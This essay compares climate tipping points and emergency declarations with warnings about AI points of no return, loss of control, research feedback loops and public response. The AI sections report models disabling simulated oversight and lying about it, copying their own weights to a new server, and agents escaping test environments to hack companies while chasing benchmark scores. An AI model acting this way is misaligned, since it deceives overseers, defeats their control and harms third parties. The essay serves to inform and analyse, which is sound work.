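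Suppose emissions in one council's area fell by 4 per cent a year both before and after it declared a climate emergency, while emissions in a neighbouring area with no declaration fell by 2 per cent a year throughout. Anyone who compared the two areas only after the declaration would find emissions falling twice as fast in the area that declared, even though the declaration had not changed the rate there.

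Researchers can deal with that by comparing the change in each area's rate, which is zero in both. But this works only if both areas would have stayed on their previous paths without a declaration. If voters had just elected a greener council, emissions might have started falling faster anyway, and researchers would wrongly attribute that to the declaration.

The likely effects are also small compared with everything else that affects emissions. If a council produces 5 per cent of its area's emissions and halves that share, the area's total falls by only 2.5 per cent. A mild winter could hide or produce a change of that size. Most of the early declarations came in 2019, shortly before the pandemic cut traffic and emissions almost everywhere. Britain's electricity was also becoming cleaner in every area, whatever the local council did.

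Spending would be easier to study, since councils publish budgets and a declaration could plausibly affect them within a year or two. A good study might compare councils that narrowly passed a motion with councils that narrowly rejected one, because the two groups probably had similar politics beforehand. There may be too few close votes to do this, because councils often approved declarations by large majorities or without opposition.

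On the evidence so far, declarations usually led to plans, and in Britain they often came with new targets. Whether the declarations reduced emissions is unknown. Any direct effect on an area's total emissions was probably small, because councils control only a small share of them.

### Councils that changed their minds

Hulme argued in 2019 that it is hard to see how a government could undeclare a climate emergency once it has declared one. English councils have since done so with a single vote. In July 2025 Durham County Council, which the right-wing party Reform UK had won that May, withdrew its 2019 declaration and declared a "care emergency" instead, to put social care and children with special needs first. Newcastle-under-Lyme, North Northamptonshire and Sandwell are among the other councils that reversed their positions in 2025 and 2026.

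When Durham's council replaced its climate emergency with a care emergency, it kept the idea that an emergency is a way to rank priorities. The care emergency gave the council no more legal power than the climate emergency had. The change supports Hulme's objection to putting one goal above all the others, since people with different goals can do the same.

Supporters of withdrawing declarations also say it saves money. In Kent, another county that Reform won in 2025, the council leader claimed that cancelling net zero work on council buildings would save £32 million over four years, and that not switching to electric vehicles would save another £7.5 million. But a declaration costs almost nothing to keep, so any savings come from cancelling projects, which a council could do without withdrawing the declaration. Cancelling a project saves money only if the council would otherwise have paid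 for it, and insulation or solar panels would also have lowered later energy bills. Only 10 of the 300 declarations in the international study made any provision for funding, so many councils may find little to save.

Another argument for withdrawing a declaration is that an emergency calls for an immediate response, but Britain's net zero target is for 2050, which in 2026 is 24 years away. As a point about language, this is hard to dispute. Emergency powers are meant to be temporary, and under Los Angeles's rules a climate emergency would need renewing nearly 300 times before 2050. Yet according to Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments in December 2020 to declare a state of climate emergency that would last until the world reached net zero.

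The argument is much weaker as a reason to delay, because total emissions matter more than the date they reach zero. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 24 years, the total equals 12 years of emissions at today's rate. If they stay level for 12 years and then fall in a straight line to zero over the next 12, the total equals 18 years at today's rate. Both paths reach net zero in 2050, but the second releases 50% more.

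Equipment also lasts a long time. A gas boiler with a 15-year life installed in 2036 would still be working in 2050, so a council that wants its buildings off gas by 2050 has to change what it buys well before then. Most of the British declarations with deadlines also aimed for 2030, which is now four years away. That is too soon for a council to dismiss as distant, though it might still drop the target because it cannot meet it.

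This reply shows that steady cuts have to begin early, but not that a council needs to call the situation an emergency or rush planning and transport decisions that will last for decades. Survey experiments found that the phrase "climate emergency" conveys no more urgency than "climate change". A council that withdrew the declaration but kept its plan, staff and budget would therefore probably lose little. Residents who care about the climate would have more reason to worry if the council cut those too.

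Reversals might eventually help researchers, who could check whether spending falls after a council withdraws its declaration. It would still be hard to tell whether the withdrawal caused the fall. Durham and Kent changed policy after a new party took control, and a party that opposes net zero would probably cut climate projects even without a declaration to withdraw.

### A court and a security council

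The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has used the idea of a climate emergency to place more duties on governments. In January 2023, Chile and Colombia asked the court what human rights law requires of states in such an emergency. In an advisory opinion published in July 2025, the judges accepted that the world is in a climate emergency. They based this on the combination of how urgently effective action is needed, how severe the effects are, and how complex the response has to be.

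Unlike dictionary definitions, this one doesn't require the danger to be sudden or unforeseen. It also doesn't mention a particular date or temperature. The court held that people have a right to a healthy climate, and that states must take particular care to prevent climate harm. They have to set targets for cutting emissions, regulate companies, and assess the effects of major projects before approving them. A majority of the judges also held that international law absolutely forbids causing irreversible damage to the ecosystems on which life depends.

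The American energy emergency shortened environmental reviews and left the public out, while the court insisted on people's rights to information, participation and access to justice. An emergency therefore doesn't have to mean less democracy, as long as the body invoking it also says which safeguards must remain. This was easier for a court than for a government, because the judges were interpreting the duties of others and did not have to build anything by a deadline.

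Advisory opinions do not bind states the way judgments do, and the court cannot force a country to cut emissions. Courts in Latin America often follow its interpretations, so the opinion will probably matter most when citizens sue their own governments. It is too early to say whether the opinion has changed any country's emissions.

Iceland has responded more narrowly, to a single tipping element. In September 2025 its government brought the possible collapse of the AMOC before the National Security Council. The climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, said this was the first time a specific climate phenomenon had gone to the council as a possible threat to the nation's existence. Ministries are now to coordinate their response and work out what further research and preparation they need, including for energy, food supplies, infrastructure and international transport.

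In securitisation terms, the minister has presented an AMOC collapse as a threat to survival and the state has accepted that view, but the measures so far are ordinary. Officials are assessing risks and writing plans, much as they might for a volcanic eruption. Nobody has suspended normal politics, and the government did not have to claim that a collapse was near. Estimates for the AMOC vary too widely for it to have given a reliable date.

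Iceland's decision also partly answers Kopp and colleagues' question about what a government would do only if it expected to cross a tipping point. Without an AMOC collapse, Icelanders have to prepare for a warmer country. A collapse could make it much colder and surround its ports with sea ice, so they might need different crops, larger energy reserves and other ways to bring in goods. Studying those options costs little, and some preparations would also help if an eruption or a war interrupted shipping.

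Preparing for a collapse does not prevent one, and Iceland, with about 400,000 people, can do little to reduce the world's emissions. The security council took up the threat too recently to judge the results. The first test will be whether the ministries receive money to carry out what their assessments recommend.

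## What AI points of no return and loss of control mean, and the grounds for them

Iceland's ministers could plan for a collapse of the AMOC without knowing when it might happen, because oceanographers broadly agree on what a collapse would be. People who warn about AI don't agree on what they are warning about. Some warn of the moment when it becomes too late to prevent a disaster, and others warn of the disaster itself. "Loss of control" can mean anything from a program that ignores an instruction to the end of humanity.

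### The last day for changing course

In *The date of AI Takeover*, a post from about 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people who want to reduce AI risk should plan around "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk" rather than the day AI systems take power, which could come years later. He was thinking partly about careers, since someone who spends years on a degree to work on the problem might finish well before any takeover and still be too late to help.

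He gave three examples. In the first, a developer still has a superhuman AI contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals will soon release their own. In the second, weaker systems spread through the economy and make so much money that opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it makes public debate so partisan that governments can no longer take the danger seriously. No AI holds political power in any of these cases, and in the last two the main obstacle is human politics.

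A reviewer on LessWrong, a forum where the post appeared, objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. A falling 1 kg ball, for example, gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. If only a net can stop it, and the net can hold 49 units, the last chance comes after 5 seconds. With a net twice as strong, it comes after 10. Nobody can use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the point depends on the net's strength. The reviewer also doubted that influence over a whole society would disappear at one identifiable moment. A pessimist could say that some of it was lost in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside all his other work to focus on the problem.

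Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return is relative, and replied that he had tied it to a "we" who have some influence to lose. He measured the loss against the influence people have now, so chances missed in the past do not count. His post had also said that influence might be lost gradually over several years.

That means he did not make the error, but the idea is still hard to apply because the date depends on who is asking and when. Researchers who can only publish papers would run out of time to act long before a government that can order data centres to shut down. Hansen's 2008 definition for the climate had the same gap, since it did not specify how far the forcing would fall. Anyone who says AI is near a point of no return should also say who would act and what they would be willing to do.

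### What counts as losing control

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. The report defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This can happen actively, when the systems undermine oversight, or passively, when people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer supervise them. The report's chapter on the subject covers only the active form.

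The European Union's code of practice for AI developers describes loss of control more broadly, as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing. That is arguably a loss of control under the European wording, because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it is not one under the Safety Report's wording, because people easily regained control.

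Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will encourage people to cry wolf about minor incidents. They propose three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Above about $1.4 billion |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction | Around $550 trillion |

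The lower line comes from a 2011 American assessment of which cyberattacks count as national events, adjusted for inflation. To see where published scenarios fall, the team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to put a price on. They ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four ended in human extinction. None was a mere deviation, the category the wiped database clearly belongs to. The published scenarios are therefore far larger disasters than the incidents that lead people to talk about loss of control today.

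The scheme is useful for sorting events by size but is a poor measure of permanence, which matters more for a point of no return. Stix and colleagues meant to plot each scenario by how severe it was and how hard it would be to stop, but they had too little information about the second, so they used the same dollar figure for both. Their chart therefore cannot distinguish a huge disaster that people can halt from a smaller one that they can't. They also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide much, because its effects are too uncertain to estimate in dollars.

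The team also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. This resembles a climate system close to a fold, which a run of unusual weather can tip. Stix and colleagues think commercial pressure will probably bring society to this state, and that a serious threat would then be very hard to avoid indefinitely. They don't estimate the real risk, but a 1 per cent chance every year, for example, would mean a 63 per cent chance over a century. They mainly advise limiting what AI systems may do and which equipment they can reach. Companies can do this without knowing where any threshold lies.

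### Evidence that a system could escape

The Safety Report lists three conditions for a severe loss of control. A system must have the necessary abilities and tend to use them against people's intentions, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. In February 2026 the report judged that current systems lacked the abilities. In laboratory tests, after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", models had disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about it. In another test, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers in the real world, and nobody had seen them combine such abilities over long periods.

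METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later studied the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The Safety Report's statement that systems lack the necessary abilities is therefore out of date for the first step of an escape. However, starting such a deployment is still much easier than keeping it going once a company is trying to stop it.

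Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, checked the quality of 19 studies of abilities and tendencies such as deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Deception had the most support, while the two studies of self-replication had conflicting results. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the laboratory, partly because researchers cannot responsibly let a dangerous system try to escape to see whether it succeeds.

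Uuk and colleagues also found that the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to use information about oneself and one's circumstances. The Safety Report, which relied on different tests, cites models that were starting to show it reliably. Uuk's team suspected that models were repeating memorised facts about themselves, while the Safety Report quotes a model that wrote in its reasoning that its task might be a test. The Safety Report's evidence bears more directly on control, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can hide a dangerous tendency.

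Uuk's team covered models only up to mid-2025, so its conclusion cannot establish how dangerous today's models are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes newer work on replication and resistance to shutdown, but it too treats this work as evidence about separate abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control. It adds that people might also lose control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system.

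### AI that speeds up AI research

Using AI to do AI research is the process in AI most like a climate feedback. Better AI can do more research, which produces still better AI. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Suppose software quality doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort (all the effort spent so far) doubles. If r is 1, quality doubles each time cumulative effort does. For quality to double once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last.

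If AI does all the research, the effort available each month rises in step with quality. By the time quality has doubled, so has the monthly effort, which halves the time needed for any given amount of work. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, later ones take:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the fifth doubling |
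|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | 64 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 7.6 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 1.6 months |

The dividing line at r = 1 corresponds to a gain of 1 in a climate feedback. But warming with a gain below 1 eventually stops, while software with r = 0.8 keeps improving, more and more slowly. When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, about nine years for r = 1.2. Real software cannot become infinitely good, so r must eventually fall as researchers run out of improvements.

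Published estimates leave it unclear whether r for AI is above or below 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated r for several narrower kinds of software and found values on both sides of 1. These estimates rely on periods when the number of researchers and computing power were both growing, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

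The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most ten times as fast, and better AI could raise that limit only by taking over more of the work. A runaway feedback therefore requires nearly complete automation as well as a high r.

The other main objection is that progress also depends on computing power. Researchers test most ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and better software does not by itself supply more of them. If research effort depends equally on labour and computing power, doubling the labour alone raises effort by only 41 per cent. With r at 1.2, each doubling of quality would then take 26 per cent longer than the last, instead of 11 per cent less time, so progress would slow rather than accelerate.

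The best recent evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that found AI capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

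Outsiders cannot check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Ben-Yami's team could test the Ditlevsens' published date for the AMOC by switching to other temperature records, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can run a comparable test here.

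Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers from the finding that recent improvements in AI added much more research labour than he had expected. That labour sped up progress without a matching acceleration in computing power, which counts against economists who thought chips would limit progress almost at once. But a shortage of computing power could still appear later, and some improvements may work only at larger scales of computing. Part of the speed-up may also have come from discoveries that happened to be easy, such as improvements in training by trial and error.

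Davidson concludes that the feedback "could go either way". He adds that automating AI research would make progress two or three times as fast even if progress did not keep accelerating, and he thinks society is not ready for that. This weaker claim does not depend on r exceeding 1. The danger it describes resembles rate-induced tipping, in which a change that a system could survive if it came slowly becomes dangerous when it comes fast.

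A high r would not amount to a loss of control. The equation describes how quickly software improves, not whether people can direct it. Rapid progress would leave less time to find dangerous behaviour, but the same AI could speed up safety research.

### What current measurements leave out

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times longer in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

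These figures are imprecise for the best models. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that one model's estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR, where she works, had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The new tasks extend the scale, but METR still had to estimate the human time for many of the longest.

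The tasks are also weighted towards work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate next is a large part of research, so a long horizon on programming tasks does not show that AI can run a laboratory.

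OpenAI published data in November 2026 on how AI performs in real work inside the company, and Google has released similar figures. These results depend on which tasks people choose to give the AI. People may keep the hardest work for themselves, which would make AI look more capable of research than it is. They may also hand over harder tasks as the AI improves, which would hide some of its progress.

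Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data contradict forecasts based on METR's tests. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, those forecasts imply task lengths 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those seen inside Google. This is strong evidence that test results overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. It is weaker evidence of how long the gap will last, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the pace METR measures. Naam argues that the gap has been widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than METR's pace between June and October.

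All these measure an agent's ability, not whether it would resist correction, whether its operators would notice, or what it could damage before they stopped it. An agent with a time horizon of a week and no internet access may be easier to control than one with a time horizon of an hour and access to a power station's controls.

### Tipping points in society

Some warnings about AI concern its gradual effects on people and institutions, which are closer to the passive form of losing control. In March 2026, researchers at Oxford and the research organisation Theia Finance Labs proposed "Silicon Boundaries", modelled on the environmental limits known as planetary boundaries. The press release *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, 2026) defines a boundary as the point at which AI's contribution to instability outweighs its benefits.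 The framework has nine dimensions, including mental health, democratic stability and financial markets. Crossing one boundary could bring others closer and trigger tipping points from which society would not recover.

The definition combines a point past which more of something does more harm than good with a tipping point, which also needs a feedback strong enough to keep the change going. A city with too many cars may have passed the first kind of point, but traffic eases if people drive less. Heavy use of AI might weaken local newspapers and leave people more dependent on AI for news, but researchers would have to show that this effect sustains itself. The press release contains no measurement of any feedback's strength and no value for any boundary. The idea is so far a plan for research, with expert scoring and indicators among the later stages of a three-year programme.

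Jakob Thomä, who heads Theia Finance Labs, contrasted these movable boundaries with the "relatively clear physical thresholds" of the climate, and gave 1.5 and 2 °C as examples. Governments negotiated those two numbers, so he repeated the confusion Kopp and colleagues complain about. Physical climate thresholds move too. Deforestation, for example, lowers the temperature at which the Amazon might die back. But his practical point, that people can shift the boundaries, holds in both fields. Regulation, digital skills and strong institutions could let a society absorb more AI safely, and reducing overfishing may help a reef survive more heat.

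### How the two kinds of claim compare

The case for a climate threshold and the case for an AI one rest on different kinds of evidence:

| | Climate tipping points | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Physical feedbacks, some of uncertain strength | A research feedback of uncertain strength, plus arguments about how goal-directed systems behave |
| Past examples | Several, including a frozen planet | Only small failures that people contained |
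| Distance to the threshold | Degrees of warming, with wide ranges | No agreed measure |
| Time for the change | About a decade for reefs, centuries or more for ice sheets | Unknown, possibly a few years or less |
| Reversibility | Differs by element | Easy for small failures, impossible for the strict degree |

Besides the research feedback, the mechanism for AI has a second part, which Uuk and colleagues call instrumental convergence. Gaining resources, staying in operation and resisting interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system that pursues a goal may do all three without anyone intending it. The argument is reasonable, and the laboratory results give it some support, but it does not establish whether training could remove the tendency or how strong it would be, whereas physicists can calculate the strength of the feedback in an ice sheet.

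The lack of past examples of AI escaping control is only slightly reassuring, because nobody had built systems like these before. It also deprives researchers of a way to check their theories. Hansen could estimate the tipping level for ice sheets from ancient sea levels, but AI researchers have no comparable record.

The AI case is weakest on how far away the threshold is. Estimates of the AMOC's threshold span several degrees, but temperature measurements at least show where the world stands in that range. The Safety Report found it difficult even to say what level of ability should trigger mandatory safeguards. If people would lose control once AI could do a week of skilled work (about 40 hours) by itself, the best public models, starting from 27 hours, would reach that level in about two months at METR's doubling rate. If the critical level were a year of work (2,000 hours), they would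 take 22 months. There may also be no critical level, since so much depends on what people allow the systems to do. Any deadline comes from assuming a threshold, as the date for the AMOC does. Rival companies and governments would also not know where the threshold is, and players in the laboratory games cooperated badly under that condition.

AI could nevertheless leave much less time. If a government takes two years to pass a law, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time at the current pace. On the other hand, AI has no close equivalent to the warming still to come from gases already in the air. If developers stopped training more capable models, people would still find new uses for existing models, but no stronger ones would follow. A decision to stop could therefore take effect much faster than a decision to cut emissions, if all the leading developers followed it.

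Greenland's slow recovery is a result from a climate model that other scientists can test. Strict loss of control is irreversible because Stix and colleagues defined it that way, and it is not known whether any real failure would meet that definition. A company can usually switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, though this becomes disruptive once hospitals or banks depend on it. Publishing an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and run, is a point of no return with an exact date, because the developer cannot recall the files whatever later tests show.

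## How publics and governments have answered warnings of imminent AI danger

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come with a date or a number of years, although there is no agreed threshold from which to calculate one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed it. The laboratories carried on, and Musk announced an AI company of his own that July. The signers had not predicted a disaster within the six months, so they were not proved wrong when no disaster had happened by that autumn.

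Kokotajlo and four co-authors were more specific in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity in 2030. The year in the title was never quite Kokotajlo's central estimate, which was 2028 when the scenario came out. In November 2025 he gave a date of about 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

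Company heads have also given dates. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it could arrive in those years and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world, and that even a president would be as powerless to stop them as one citizen trying to stop the American army. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. The article's subtitle attributes a stronger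 claim to him, that AI will probably kill most of us.

Christiano has also put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts it near 50 per cent over three years, but only if the laboratories fail to take precautions, a condition that a shorter headline could easily omit. Together, the two figures imply that the risk rises. If the first year passes safely, the second and third would each have to carry a risk of about 25 per cent to bring the three-year total to 50 per cent.

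The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but they gave no date. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, all from companies building advanced AI, and Willison (2026) later gave the number as 1,324. OpenAI backed the letter, saying the world might need to slow down "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argued that companies and governments have to lay the groundwork early because it will be too late to start once they need it.

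The letter's claim is also about a point of no return, but it requires much less evidence than Christiano's. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2040 could sign the letter, since agreements between rival companies and countries take years to negotiate.

### Forecasters who expect more time

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, about the future of AI. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median superforecaster gave an 80 per cent chance that AI will outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century. If that does happen, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

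A median date of 2047 allows a small chance of a much earlier date, so it does not contradict a warning of a 10 per cent chance next year. It is much harder to reconcile with Christiano's view, in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress on software tasks, where its forecasts can be tested soonest. Experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. The best models at the time could manage 1.5 hours. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, or about nine months at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, though METR measured that rate at 50 per cent success. This possible error is a reason to trust the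 2047 date less, but it would not make the date wrong, because most occupations involve much more than programming.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against urgency in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect the change to take decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to build products and people have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on access can keep AI under control. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, which they say would make society more fragile.

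*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan also co-wrote, reports forecasts from 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030. That would be a large change, but it looks more like the spread of a useful tool than an AI takeover.

The argument from slow adoption is strong for jobs and the economy but weaker for loss of control, because a system can be dangerous before customers adopt it. The worst incidents of 2026 began inside companies' own tests, which didn't depend on businesses reorganizing to use AI.

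### What urgent messages do to an audience

Critics have long complained that stories about human extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read none.

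The threatening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment they lowered the impact people expected from those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third experiment. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

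This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about both. It doesn't show whether legislators can attend to both, since a parliament has limited time for bills. It also doesn't show whether the danger described in the headlines seemed worse because it was close.

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested whether people respond more strongly to AI forecasts with nearer dates. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults. Some read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in a wide range of jobs by either 2026, 2030 or 2060, and others read no forecast. Nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, or more willing to support retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. People who read any of the three forecasts were slightly more concerned than those who read none, but their policy preferences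 did not differ.

The university's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), says inconsistently that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. They may be right, but a significant result for one date and none for the others does not by itself show that the dates differed in their effects. The safest reading is that moving the forecast 34 years closer did not increase worry. The experiment was about jobs, so a nearer date for an AI takeover might still have a different effect.

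In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI on six themes. They repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four at a time and asked which would most and least move them to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last overall. The researchers think people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to imagine a danger nobody has experienced.

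The method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether the lowest-ranked theme would persuade people who heard nothing else. People also often misjudge what would persuade them. Still, the result makes extinction a doubtful choice for a campaign with room for only one message.

A long argument may change people's views more than a headline does. At a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unrestrained AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The least informed changed their minds most. But the attendees had chosen to come, half of them already put the risk at 50 per cent or more, and there was no comparison group. People who would never go to such a talk are much less likely to change their views in a similar way.

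### Whether the 2026 incidents were focusing events

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had favoured moving fast. He said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that the world might have to pace AI development.

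The research firm Engagious was testing messages at the time. In late July it played focus groups a script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering became plausible to both liberals and conservatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the effect as sizable but gives no figure. The firm also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

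Most of the participants had not heard of the attack before, which is some evidence that it was not a focusing event for the public. It damaged companies rather than injuring people, and it left no pictures like those of a flooded street.

The polls point the same way. In May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that over 70 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a late September poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the figure was 64 per cent. The polls came from different organisations, so they do not show that concern fell, but they show no sign of a large rise either. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that other measures of worry did go up. Company heads' warnings were also in the news that month, so it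 is hard to attribute this increase to the incidents alone.

The incident had a clearer effect on people inside the industry. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared one week after the disclosure, and the heads of several leading companies backed a slowdown in September. The organisers had probably begun work on the letter before 21 July, since gathering more than 1,100 signatures from competing companies in a week is hard. The letter therefore looks more like the prepared remedy that Birkland described than a spontaneous reaction.

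Governments have also begun to respond to the incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their agents got out of tests and hacked other systems. Investigating how companies contain their tests is a narrower remedy than slowing AI development, but it addresses what went wrong.

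### What governments did about the warnings

President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. In November Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law for the companies with the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait is about half to four-fifths of the time AI's time horizon takes to double at the current rate measured by METR.

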